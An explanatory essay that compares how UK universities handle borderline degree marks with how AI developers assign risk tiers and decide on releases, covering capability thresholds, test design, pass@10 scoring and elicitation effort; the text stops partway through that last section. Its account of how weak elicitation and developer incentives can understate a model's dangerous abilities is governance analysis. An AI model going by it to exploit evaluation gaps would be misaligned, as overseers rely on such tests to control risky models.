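# Borderline degree candidates and human overrides of AI risk tiers and release thresholds

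## How degree marks and AI test results become categories

UK universities sort their graduates into degree classes, and the companies that build the most capable AI models sort those models into risk tiers. Both compare a measurement with a threshold set in advance, and much depends on which side the result falls. In both cases, people at the end of the process have some discretion over results close to the threshold.

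Suppose a student finishes with an average of 69 per cent at a university where a first, the highest class, begins at 70. Her average puts her in the class below, an upper second, but her examiners may be able to award a first anyway. Suppose also that an AI developer has decided that any model able to complete half of a set of expert-level biology tasks needs much stronger protection against misuse, and that its new model completes 47 per cent. This score puts the model in the lower tier, where the company can release it with its existing protections, but someone at the company still has to decide whether the score reflects what the model can do.

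### From marks to a degree class

The honours degree, the standard bachelor's degree in the UK, has four classes: first, upper second (written 2:1), lower second (2:2) and third. The boundaries are usually 70, 60, 50 and 40 per cent, according to *Principles for Effective Degree Algorithm Design*, guidance from Universities UK, which represents the country's universities. These boundaries are conventions, and some universities use a different marking scale. But the class still matters after graduation. Many postgraduate courses, for example, require at least a 2:1.

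*Bachelors’ degree classification algorithms* (2025), a report by England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, describes three stages in deciding a student's degree class. First, academics mark each essay, exam or project. The university then combines those marks into one mark for each module, a separately taught and examined part of the degree. Finally, it puts the module marks through a degree algorithm, which is a written set of rules and involves no AI.

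Credits measure the size of a module. A full-time year normally carries 120 credits, so a three-year degree comes to 360. A 40-credit dissertation counts twice as much as a 20-credit module. Most universities take a weighted mean of the marks, in which each counts according to its credits and, usually, its year. Say the student with 69 took six 20-credit modules in her final year and scored 74, 72, 72, 71, 71 and 60, which average 70. Her second-year average was 67. Her university ignores the first year and counts the final year double, so her result is (67 + 2 × 70) ÷ 3 = 69.

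How far she falls short depends on that choice of weights. Universities UK's *Degree Algorithm Practice in 2020* surveyed 69 institutions and found that 73 per cent used a weighted mean. The most common weighting was one-third to two-thirds, but only eleven institutions used it. Six weighted the two years equally, which would give this student 68.5. Four counted only the final year, which would give her 70 and a first. One respondent wrote of these ratios, "I don't think anyone actually knows why they have chosen this precise ratio", adding that it mostly makes very little difference. That is probably true for most students, but the ratio can decide the class of a student within a mark of a boundary.

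The board of examiners, a committee of academics, confirms the marks and awards the class. It normally includes an external examiner, a senior academic from another university who reads a sample of the students' work and checks that the standard matches that of other universities. The practice dates from 1832, when the new University of Durham brought in examiners from Oxford to assure the public that its degrees were worth as much as Oxford's. English regulation no longer requires external examiners, though universities still use them. The Office for Students doubts how much their approval proves about the final class. External examiners mostly sample work module by module, so they can be right about every mark without examining the formula that turns the marks into a degree class.

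In the 2020 survey, 85 per cent of universities had some policy for students just below a degree boundary, counting those that only round up the last half mark. The most common borderline zone was two percentage points, which Universities UK recommends as the maximum. The zone is meant to soften the boundary, but it creates another strict cutoff. Only students with at least 68 are reconsidered for the class that starts at 70, so a student with 67.99 misses out.

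### From test results to a risk tier

An AI developer's equivalent of the class boundary is the capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies and defines these thresholds as levels at which specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. The capabilities include helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, attacking computer systems, and automating AI research. Developers test for them with question sets, practical tasks, and trials in which people attempt something difficult with the model's help.

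Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, although the worry is about harm. Other industries set limits on harm itself. American aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this kind of limit a risk threshold and consider it more principled than a capability threshold. But they think nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe reliably enough to compare it with a limit. They therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. This means the tests measure a stand-in for risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point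 out that capability shows harm is possible but often leaves out circumstances that also affect how likely it is, such as who the attackers are.

A series of rising thresholds divides models into risk tiers, each with its own safeguards. Some safeguards restrict use, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and others protect the model from theft. The release gate is a separate point at which the company decides whether to release the model. A model that crosses a threshold can still pass the gate if the safeguards for its new tier are ready. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold but the stronger safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was complete. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers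 withhold a model or halt development when it crosses a threshold, while others move to stronger safeguards.

Real cases are seldom as tidy as 47 against 50. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold concerning the automation of AI research. The company added that it was finding this threshold harder and harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A near miss of this kind is a mixed body of evidence held up against a description in words. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a stiffer standard, under which a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same finding. A weighted mean passes that test easily, because anyone with the marks and the formula will get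 69. (Whether two markers would have given the same marks in the first place is another matter.)

### The two procedures side by side

| | Degree class | AI risk tier |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Marks for work the student has done | Results on tests of dangerous abilities |
| Who measures | The academics who mark the modules | Mostly the developer's own staff, sometimes outside testers |
| Who decides | The board of examiners | The developer's leadership |
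| Effect of a higher score | A higher class | A higher tier, with stricter safeguards |
| Favourable result | The higher class | The lower tier, or permission to release |
| Who bears the cost of a mistake | The student if the class is too low; employers and other graduates if it is too high | The public if the tier is too low; the developer and its users if it is too high |

The columns run in opposite directions, because a higher score helps the student but restricts the model. Moving the student from 69 up to a first is lenient, and is a favourable override, meaning a human decision that departs from the rule toward the result that the person being judged, or the decider, would like. Treating the model's 47 as if it were 50 also rounds the score up, but it is a cautious override because the result is stricter.

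Scoring just below the line also has opposite effects for students and AI models. A university's borderline zone gives a student who falls slightly short a chance of the better result. A developer's safety margin is a deliberate gap between the danger level and the lower test result that triggers action, so a model inside the gap gets the stricter treatment even though it has not reached the danger level. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave it out.

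The incentives are reversed too. A student has good reason to show her best work, since a bad day can lower her mark, whereas a developer saves money and time when its model does badly in testing. Koessler and colleagues list, as one argument against risk thresholds, that they may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, and capability tests seem open to the same problem. The student also has no seat on the board of examiners, while the developer usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and makes the decision. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that even under the EU code, providers choose how much risk is acceptable, provided they fix the tiers in advance. A university is not wholly neutral either, since good results help it in league tables, but it has much less at stake in any one student's result than a developer has in a new model's.

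Nobody appears to have published this comparison between borderline degrees and AI thresholds. The closest work may be *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that grades AI systems from Poor to Excellent by the share of their responses that are unsafe. "Excellent" requires no more than 0.1 per cent, and "Good" means roughly level with a reference system. These grades resemble degree classes, but the safer system gets the better grade, so the developer wants a high grade just as a student does, and the reversal seen with risk tiers disappears. The comparison between elevating a student and overriding a risk tier is therefore an analogy that still needs testing. It already looks weak in at least one respect, because a degree mark records what a student did, while a capability test estimates what a model could do in the hands of a determined user. Testers can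 fail to draw out an ability that the model has, so better prompting might raise its score from 47 to 55 within a month, while the student's 69 would not change.

### Three acts that pass for discretion

The student with 69 could end up with a first by three quite different routes, and people tend to call all of them discretion.

Her university might apply a second fixed statistic. Under the kind of rule many universities use, a student within two points of the boundary gets the higher class if at least half of her final-year credits carry marks above it. She has such marks in 100 of her 120 credits, so she gets the first. Other universities use a different statistic, such as a median. No one exercises any judgement, and she could have worked out the result before the board met. In the 2020 survey, 23 institutions settled borderline cases through a second algorithm alone. This is not strictly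 an override, because the full rules already entitle her to a first. Universities UK objects instead that a university needing a second formula may have left something out of the original one. A developer would be doing the same if it decided in advance that any model within five points of a threshold must go through a further trial with its own pass mark.

The board might instead use its judgement. It could decide that the 60 is out of character with the rest of her work and conclude that she is a first-class student. Nine institutions in the survey left borderline cases to a board, and another ten used a second algorithm to pick out the cases a board should see. Universities have been moving away from board discretion for years, and Universities UK wants any adjustment to be rule-based and anonymous. Anthropic also used judgement in its finding on Claude Opus 4.6, but to fill a gap the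 threshold had left. It did not override a number, since it reported none that settled the question. A clear favourable override would be a developer keeping a model in the lower tier after it scored 52 against a threshold of 50, because the tasks, on reflection, seemed too easy.

The last route is to change the rule itself. The Office for Students found that the University of West London did this in 2015-16, when it began to leave out each student's lowest 20 credits in both the second and final years and introduced a new numerical rule for borderline cases. Such a discounting rule removes the student's 60, raising her final-year average to 72 and her overall result to at least 70.3. She gets a first, as does everyone with similar marks in later years, without any examiner considering their cases. The regulator holds that a change of algorithm should not produce a higher class for the same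 achievement, and it now expects universities to report changes that their own modelling shows will increase the share of firsts and upper seconds. In May 2026 Anthropic also revised a rule, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, on the grounds that the new wording better matched the threat it had in mind. That may well be a good reason, but a revision differs from a judgement about one model because it applies to every later model and can remove a borderline case before anyone has to decide it. Timing therefore matters in the EU code, and CSET notes that tiers fixed beforehand stop a provider from adjusting its tolerance just before a release.

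When someone restricts one of these acts, institutions can also switch to another. The regulator's 2025 report criticised two features of degree algorithms: leaving out the lowest marks and taking the best result from several formulas. According to *Superseding a bad mark isn’t the same as deleting it*, a commentary on the higher education policy site Wonkhe, universities seem to be responding by dropping these features and widening the borderline zone, or by keeping the second calculation and renaming it a "borderline profile check".

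## How UK examiners move a borderline candidate up a class

UK universities follow much the same steps when they reconsider a student just below a class boundary, whether they call the process a borderline zone or a profile check. Staff calculate the student's weighted mean, round it and check whether it falls in the zone. They apply a further criterion to students in the zone, and the board of examiners then confirms each class and records its reasons in the minutes. Many boards have little left to decide by then, because the further criterion has already determined the class. Universities differ mostly in what that criterion is, so the same marks can earn a first at one and an upper second at another.

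### Rounding and the edge of the zone

Rounding can move a candidate up a class before examiners consider whether she is borderline. At the workshops that Universities UK held alongside its 2020 survey, university staff agreed that a final mark within half a point of a boundary should round up to it, so that 69.5 counts as 70. Fifteen universities in the survey did only this for students near a boundary. Where a university also has a borderline zone, rounding narrows it from the top. Under *Appendix C*, Imperial College London's guidance for its boards, an undergraduate is borderline if her average is within two percentage points of the next class. Because 69.50 has already become 70, the zone below a first runs from 68.00 to 69.49. Nottingham rounds the average to a whole number and then treats only a 69, 59 or 49 as borderline, according to the University of Nottingham's *Honours and Integrated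 Masters degrees*, so its zone for a first starts at 68.5.

Rounding more than once can move a borderline candidate up a class. The University of Glasgow grades work on a scale from 0 to 22 and averages the results into a grade point average (GPA). Under its *Guide to the Assessment Regulations*, staff round each year's GPA to one decimal place, average the years, and round again. If a student's two honours years come to 17.25 and 17.58, staff round them to 17.3 and 17.6, average those to get 17.45, and round that to 17.5, which is an automatic first. If staff rounded only at the end, her average would be 17.42, which rounds to 17.4, a borderline case. Universities UK recommends rounding only the final mark, although many student record systems accept only whole numbers for modules.

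Rounding can also cost a student marks. *Revised Guidelines on Discretion* (Butcher, 2014), a paper for Glasgow's Academic Standards Committee, describes an invented student, Angus, whose course scores nearly all end just below .5 and so round down. His official GPA is 14.6, but his unrounded scores average 15.0. Boards at the time could look at the unrounded figure before deciding a student's class.

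The University of Cumbria will stop rounding at the first-class boundary. Its *Short Summary of Changes for 2026/27* raises the minimum for a first from 69.5 to 70 for awards from October 2028.

### Mean and median at St Andrews

The University of St Andrews marks modules on a 20-point scale. Under its *Classification policy* (2025), a student with a mean of 16.5 or more gets a first, whatever her median. A student with a mean between 16.0 and 16.4 gets a first if her median is 16.5 or more, and an upper second otherwise. Both the mean and the median are weighted by module credits.

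The median helps because it doesn't depend on how low a bad mark is. A student with seven marks of 17 and one of 10 has a mean of 16.1, below the boundary, although seven of her eight modules are first-class. Her median is 17, so she gets the first. If the 10 had been a 4, her median would still be 17, but her mean would be 15.4, too low for the median to count.

From 2007/8 to 2009/10, the University of St Andrews used a version of this rule that left room for judgement. For a student with a mean of 16.00 to 16.49, a median of 16.50 or more gave a first, as it does now. A median of 16.00 to 16.49 sent the student to a Special Classification Board, and a lower median gave an upper second. St Andrews later abolished the discretionary range but kept the median. Its *Degree classifications at the University* now states that it uses no discretionary border zones.

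Three imaginary candidates, each with eight modules of equal size and a mean of 16.05, show what changed.

| Candidate | Module marks | Median | Rule of 2007/8 to 2009/10 | Present rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.0, 17.0, 16.8, 16.6, 16.5, 15.5, 14.6, 14.4 | 16.55 | First | First |
| B | 18.5, 18.0, 16.4, 16.3, 16.1, 15.6, 14.0, 13.5 | 16.2 | Referred to the board | Upper second |
| C | 18.5, 18.0, 16.4, 16.0, 15.9, 15.6, 14.4, 13.6 | 15.95 | Upper second | Upper second |

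A has five first-class marks out of eight, none of them spectacular, and three weaker ones that pull her mean down. B and C both did better than A in their best two modules, but those are their only first-class marks. What separates B from C is half a mark in total across the two modules in the middle of the list, and under the old rule that half mark was worth a hearing. C missed one by 0.05. (The present policy works to one decimal place, which would have rounded her median up to 16.0 and sent her to the board as well.)

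### B's case before the board

B's tutor, arguing for her, would have to start with her median of 16.2, because the median is the published criterion. Three of her modules scored 16.4, 16.3 and 16.1. If each of those marks had been 0.3 higher, her median would have been 16.5 and she would have had a first without the board having to consider her case. Nobody can mark an essay to within 0.3 on a 20-point scale. The University of Glasgow, which uses a slightly longer scale, treats a gap of up to two whole points between a marker and a moderator as a minor disagreement. The tutor can also say that B has twice produced better work than anything A handed in.

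Against this, marking errors can raise marks as well as lower them. If the same three marks were 0.3 lower, her median would be 15.9, too low for the board to consider her case. Her mean already includes her two outstanding modules, which offset a 14.0 and a 13.5, the second of which only just reaches the upper second range. Giving her extra credit for them would count them twice. Six of her eight modules are also below first-class standard, which counts against giving her a first.

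On these numbers, the board should probably have left B where she was. It might reasonably have raised her if it knew something the numbers don't show, such as that the 18.5 was for a long dissertation and the 13.5 for an optional module outside her subject. Examiners often mean this kind of thing when they talk about the quality of a student's work as opposed to her average. Under the present rule, no one considers such arguments. Other universities have tried to include quality in a formula, either by counting how much of a student's work reached the higher class or by considering her project separately.

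### Counting credits

Counting the credits above the class boundary is much more common. In the 2020 Universities UK survey, 19 universities with a second formula calculated that share across all credits, and 20 calculated it across final-year credits.

At the University of Glasgow, a student with a GPA of 17.1 to 17.4 gets a first if at least half of her weighted grades are As, a rule the university calls "a calculation, not a discretion". Heriot-Watt University's *Policy for Undergraduate Degree-Classification Borderline Cases* (2019) also sets the threshold at half, so a student with an average of 68.5 and 180 credits that count towards her class needs 90 of them at grade A before the board can recommend a first. The University of Nottingham sets it at two-thirds of either the final year's credits or the final two years' credits combined, and a student who meets either test should get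 the higher class.

These rules are similar to using the median. If a student's median is at or above the boundary, at least half of her credits must be too. The reverse is usually true, but it can fail when exactly half of her credits are at or above the boundary, because one of the two middle marks is then below it and their average may be too. A rule of "at least half" is therefore slightly more generous than a median.

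Candidate A has 62.5 per cent of her marks in the first class, so she would pass a test set at half. She falls short of two-thirds overall, so under a rule like Nottingham's, at least three of her five first-class marks would have to come from her four final-year modules. Candidate B, with a quarter of marks in the first class, fails all of these tests.

Counting credits can also put a student with a lower average above one with a higher average. At Glasgow, a grade of B is worth at least 15 points. One student there could have four courses at 15, one at 14 and three at 13, and another could have three at 15 and five at 14. After Glasgow's rounding their GPAs are 14.2 and 14.4, both on the borderline between a lower and an upper second. The student with 14.2 gets the upper second because half her grades are at B, while the student with 14.4 gets the lower second because only three of eight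 are.

*Guidance on Discretion* (Butcher, 2013) reviewed the first year in which Glasgow's boards used the test, and reported their observation that students with lower GPAs than before were moving up a class. This need not be a mistake, since a university may think that regularly reaching the higher standard matters more than the average. But it should then be ready to explain why it uses the average to classify everyone else.

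Another difficulty is whether to weight the years again when counting first-class credits. The student from the previous section, with a mean of 69, earned first-class marks in 100 of her 120 final-year credits. Suppose she earned none in her second year. Without weighting, 100 of her 240 credits are first-class, or 42 per cent, and she fails a test that requires half. But her university gives the final year double weight. If the count uses that weight too, her share is five-sixths of two-thirds, or 56 per cent, and she passes.

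Glasgow has changed its rules on whether examiners should apply the year weighting again when they decide a borderline case. Butcher set out both sides in 2013. The weighting has already helped to put the student in the borderline zone, so using it again looks like double counting. But in some subjects the final year builds on everything before it and may deserve the emphasis both times. In 2014 the university let each board choose, provided it treated all its candidates alike. The present regulations require boards to use the weights. Universities UK, however, advises universities not to reconsider a student on her final-year performance if the main formula already favours that year.

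The University of Surrey's Senate approved a borderline rule based on the final year alone on 22 April 2026, with immediate effect, according to the university's *Academic and student regulations for the 2025/26 academic year*. Its *New approach to considering borderline final class degree classifications* explains that a student within two points of a boundary gets the higher class if her final-year average falls in it. Where the final year already counts double, such a test can oddly give the higher class to the student with the lower overall average. A student who averaged 64 in her second year and 70 in her final year has an overall average of 68 and gets a first, while a student who averaged 74 and then 67 has 69.3 and doesn't get a first.

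### What a strong project is worth

Only three universities in the 2020 survey used the mark for a dissertation, portfolio or performance to settle borderline cases. According to Butcher, Glasgow's guidelines forbade boards to give the dissertation extra weight. The University of Edinburgh's *Exam Borderlines Policy* for its School of Informatics lists project quality as a factor for master's students but not for undergraduates. It also lets examiners consider whether a student did well in courses where marks are generally low.

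The most exact version comes from electrical engineering at Imperial. Imperial College London's *EEE Algorithm for considering the classification of borderline cases*, which the department approved in December 2023, turns an excellent project or exam average into extra marks. (The document appears on a test version of Imperial's website and not on the public one, so the department may have changed the formula since.) For a first, the calculation is:

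- marks earned by the project = 1.5 × (project mark − 80) ÷ 5
- marks earned by the exams = 1.5 × (final-year exam average − 77) ÷ 5

The department takes the larger result, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and caps it at 1.5. It adds this number to the student's overall average and awards a first if the total is more than 69.5. The formula leaves out students with mitigating circumstances such as illness, whom the board considers separately.

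A student with an average of 69.0 and a project mark of 83 gets a first, because the project adds 0.9 to her average and brings it to 69.9. With 81 for the project she would gain only 0.3 and stay in the class below. Each extra project mark is worth 0.3, so a student at 69.0 needs a project mark of more than 81.7, and a student at 68.5 needs more than 83.3. The requirement is lower at the boundary between a lower and an upper second, where both the project and the exams start to earn extra marks at 65. A student with 59.0 needs a project mark of only about 67.

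The formula contradicts its explanation at the very bottom of the zone. According to the explanation, a student with an average of 68 moves up if her project scores 85 or more. But a score of 85 adds 1.5, which takes her to exactly 69.5, and the formula requires more than 69.5. Even a perfect project would not help, because the addition is capped at 1.5. The examiners would still need some judgement here, since they would have to choose between the wording and the arithmetic.

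This formula rewards a single high mark rather than the consistency rewarded by rules that count credits, so it would suit someone like B better than someone like A. It also counts the project twice if the project is already part of the overall average. In its favour, the formula sets a high bar for a first. A mark above 80 is rare in most British subjects, and an examiner could fairly say that a student who earns one for her largest piece of independent work has shown something that an average of 69 doesn't reflect.

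The case of the student with 69 shows how much the result depends on the borderline test. This comparison changes only the test and keeps her mean the same. It again assumes that none of her second-year marks reached 70 and that the 74 was for her project.

| Test modelled on | Her result | Class |
|---|---|---|
| University of St Andrews: median of all marks | Below 70 | Upper second |
| Heriot-Watt University: half of all credits | 42 per cent | Upper second, at the board's discretion |
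| University of Glasgow: half of all credits, weighted by year | 56 per cent | First |
| University of Nottingham: two-thirds of final-year credits | 83 per cent | First |
| University of Surrey: final-year average | 70 | First |
| Imperial College London: outstanding project or exams | No mark above 74 | Upper second |

In practice, each university would also have calculated her mean in its own way, so the table shows only one of several sources of difference. All six tests are defensible, and only Heriot-Watt's leaves much to the examiners' judgment. A fixed rule makes decisions consistent within a university, but not between universities.

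### What is left for the board

Glasgow took about a decade to remove discretion from its boards. In 2012 it agreed on common guidelines under which boards were to look first at the share of a student's grades in the higher class. They could then consider unrounded scores, an oral examination or, where the main calculation did not already favour the final year, the student's improvement over time. Boards could no longer rank students against one another.

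Some external examiners disliked the result. One thought that classes might now be awarded "consistently but not always fairly". Another, whose comments Butcher attached to her 2013 review, had spent a lot of time assessing borderline work the day before the meeting, then found that external examiners' views no longer mattered. "The role of examiners and board members has effectively been eradicated", this examiner wrote, adding that mathematics marks vary far more than essay marks, so the same average can mean different things.

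The 2014 revision restored some of the boards' discretion. A board could decide, for example, that a single D grade ruled out a first, even for a student with As for half of her grades, as long as it applied this rule to everyone. The University of Glasgow's *Guide to the Code of Assessment* (2025) records that boards lost all discretion over borderline classes from session 2021-22. This change helps some students. Angus, whose GPA of 14.6 once left his class to a board's discretion, would now receive an upper second automatically, because that class starts at 14.5.

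Other universities have moved in the same direction. Fayers (2015), who chaired an undergraduate examination board at Queen Mary University of London, noted that new procedures in 2014 had left the board with much less discretion within a zone of one point. The University of Nottingham's *Borderline award automation* (2024) announced a tool that does the borderline calculation for exam officers. Heriot-Watt relies more on judgement. Its policy is explicitly not meant as a formula, and boards must also weigh other key factors in a discipline, such as the requirements of a professional body.

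Imperial College London falls between these positions. Its guidance lets each department choose its own criteria, but they must take the form of an algorithm. A faculty committee has to approve them in advance, and students must be able to read them before the board meets. The board minutes its reasons for moving a student up or refusing to. In a routine case, one sentence is enough, stating that the candidate was in the zone and did or did not meet the criterion. The university can check the minutes if the student appeals or complains to the national ombudsman for higher education, and can use them to spot trends across departments. Moving up a class does not change the marks, so a student who moves up from 69 will have a first on her certificate and an average of 69 on her transcript.

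Examiners have more discretion when illness or another misfortune has affected a student's work. If a student passed an exam while she was ill, an Imperial board can consider her for a higher class from further below the boundary than usual, and the regulations do not specify how far. The board might recalculate her average without the affected modules, or look at the pattern of her remaining marks. It may also conclude that too little unaffected work remains to support any decision.

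The University of St Andrews applies a fixed rule to most candidates whose results were affected by misfortune. Staff calculate the degree class with and without the affected results and award the higher one, provided those results make up no more than a quarter of the credits. If they make up more, the case goes to a senior officer with the school's recommendation and a minute of its discussion. Glasgow has never let boards move a candidate up because of misfortune. It sets aside the affected assessment or gives the student a fresh attempt. Butcher explained that considering the circumstances again at the borderline would mean speculating about work the student never did.

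Imperial College London has abolished the borderline zone for master's students who started in 2025/26, keeping only the allowance for illness and similar circumstances. Its *Changes to Academic Regulations 2026/27* makes this explicit in a new paragraph. Students who started earlier keep their old rules, some of which are awkward. On programmes that require 70 in both the overall average and the project, a student with an average of 68.00 and a project mark of 70.00 can be considered for a distinction, but one with 69.49 and 69.99 cannot, because she has narrowly missed both marks. Imperial's undergraduates still have their two-point zone.

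### How common each practice is

Two surveys show that the sector has moved towards rules. For Universities UK's *Understanding Degree Algorithms*, published in 2017, 112 institutions described how they dealt with borderline students. An algorithm decided automatically at 47, and a board used its discretion at 27. Another 17 used rules to identify the students and a board to judge them, while 18 did not consider borderline cases. Boards therefore had some part in the decision at about 39 per cent of institutions, compared with 28 per cent in the 2020 survey. The size of the drop is uncertain because the surveys covered different sets of universities and worded the options differently, but universities described a move away from discretion in both. In the 2017 survey, one reported that its students had consistently pushed to remove discretion.

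In 2020, Universities UK found that 58 of 67 responding universities considered borderline cases (another table in the same report implies 57). Twenty used the usual two-point zone, eight used one point and two used three. In their latest reviews, universities had changed their borderline policy more often than any other part of the degree algorithm.

Staff at the 2020 workshops defended the practice mainly by arguing that marking is inexact and that one outlier can easily skew the mean of a few module marks. Those who objected pointed out that students have already had a good deal of help before they reach the borderline, since their university may have let them resit a module, marked their work twice, dropped their worst results and rounded up their average. They also worried that the zone becomes a new, lower boundary. Universities UK had warned in 2017 that upgrading everyone in the zone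 would have this effect, and called such blanket upgrades unacceptable.

In 2020 Universities UK published principles meant to keep the borderline zone while limiting the harm it does. Besides setting the two-point limit and calling for anonymous, rule-based decisions, it ruled out extra rounding at the zone's lower edge and told universities not to reward the same thing twice. Several of the rules described above do not fully fit these principles. Heriot-Watt still lets the board use its judgement, and Imperial's project formula and Glasgow's weighted count both reward something that the mean has probably already rewarded. Universities UK would prefer universities to improve their marking, for instance by training markers to agree on standards.

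Workshop participants also noticed that borderline policies nearly always move students up, never down. A student whom one poor mark puts just below a boundary may get a second look, but no one reviews a student whom one brilliant mark puts just above it. Suppose a candidate D joins the three at St Andrews, with marks of 19.5, 19.5, 19.0, 15.5, 15.0, 14.5, 14.5 and 14.5. Her mean is exactly 16.5, so she gets a first regardless of her median, which is 15.3. Yet she has fewer first-class marks than A, and a lower median than B or C, who both get an upper second. If the mean is too crude to trust at 16.4, it is also too crude to trust at 16.5. One can still defend leaving D alone, since she reached the published boundary and the university would be breaking a promise if it took the first away.

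## How AI developers set a risk tier and decide on release

At many UK universities, a formula settles a borderline student's degree class before the board of examiners meets. AI developers have few such formulas. Their tests produce numbers, but staff must judge whether those numbers mean the model has a capability that the company has described in words. A model is usually borderline because people who have seen the same evidence disagree about what it shows.

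Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each publish a framework for these decisions. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic listed the July version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as the newest. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026. Google's framework covers the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, and OpenAI uses it alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

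The four companies follow much the same process. Staff test a model and judge whether it has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they add safeguards and judge how much risk remains. Someone senior then approves the release or holds it back.

### The wording of the thresholds

All four companies worry that a model could help people with modest skills or resources to make a biological weapon, but none of them names a test score at which it would. Anthropic sets its threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. OpenAI puts a model in the second of three tiers if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Google looks for help that leads to more "expected harm at severe scale". Meta rates a model as high risk if its release could "substantially contribute" to an attack, which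 it defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome, a phrase that also needs judgement.

Developers also need a baseline for judging how much a model helps. OpenAI compares the model with the tools people had in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For its higher threshold, on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. Fixing the baseline in the past keeps the threshold from rising as public models improve, so a new model could cross it even if it helps a novice no more than last year's chatbots did.

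The model that completed 47 per cent of its expert-level biology tasks fell short of its company's 50 per cent mark, but it is not below any of these four thresholds in the way that 69 is below 70. Someone chose 50 per cent by judging what share of such tasks a model must get right before it would significantly help a novice. A colleague who thinks 40 per cent is enough disagrees about what the threshold means, and rerunning the test won't resolve that disagreement.

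Of these thresholds, the one for automating AI research has the most precise number. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. A doubled pace means two normal years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would therefore require a gain of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year.

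That still leaves a good deal to judgement. Staff have to find a measure of overall AI progress, estimate how fast it would have gone without much help from AI, and compare the present pace with both that estimate and the fastest sustained progress of earlier years. They also have to separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computers. They may count a doubling that they "observe or expect". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of November 2026 in which Anthropic based its determination that it had met the threshold on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

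In July, Anthropic had also ruled that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold was meant to mark the point at which progress becomes self-reinforcing. The company admitted that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Google has a similar threshold without a number, for models whose use leads to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Meta uses nearly the same words and suggests a way to measure this. The model would have to reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of their publication, and do so for at least two recent benchmarks within 18 months in each of several fields, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge. Outsiders could check this more easily than Anthropic's doubling.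 But the result would depend on how hard other people make their benchmarks, and one unusually difficult test could keep a model below the threshold while research was speeding up.

### Choosing the tests

Before choosing a test, a developer has to decide whether a model needs testing at all, because companies update their models constantly and a full assessment takes time. Google repeats its assessment only if a new version has meaningfully better abilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting the earlier one. Meta presumes that a model with minor changes belongs in the same tier as the original. Both rules are sensible, but someone still has to judge which changes are minor.

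The student with 69 knew beforehand which pieces of work would count, but Meta has no fixed set of tests and chooses them according to what a model seems able to do. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, saying they could miss new dangers or be stricter than the real danger required.

Tests are much better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. OpenAI explains that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has. A model that fails textbook questions in virology is very unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus, but one that answers them all may still lack the practical knowledge that laboratory work requires. Quick tests are therefore enough for weak models but stop being useful for strong ones, so the developer has to turn to slower evidence, such as expert attempts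 to misuse the model or long studies by outside testers.

Assessments of the strongest models already rely partly on expert judgement. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of further information from Anthropic. That estimate may well have been right, but another expert could have given the trend less weight.

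Meta's screening test for cyberattacks is the closest equivalent to a degree class boundary. Testers start with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single machine with minimal defences, and give the model ten attempts at each. The score, called pass@10, is the chance that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds. A model that scores below 75 per cent in every category of challenge goes into the lowest tier, "moderate or lower", without harder tests. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta tests it on realistic attacks against company networks and large bodies of code.

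A model can score 75 even if it fails most of its attempts. If it has a 13 per cent chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.87 to the power of ten, or about 25 per cent, which gives it a score of 75. The score also depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten scores 65 with ten attempts and 88 with twenty, so a tester who allowed twenty would send it on for harder tests. Meta's rules nevertheless leave little room for discretion. A model that scores 74 in every category stays in the lowest tier, and Meta has no borderline zone for reconsidering it.

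### Effort spent drawing out a model's abilities

A test result also depends on how hard the testers try. They can let a model reason at length, give it software tools, take the best of many answers, or train it further to stop refusing dangerous requests. An attacker might do all of this, so a developer that does less will probably underestimate the danger.

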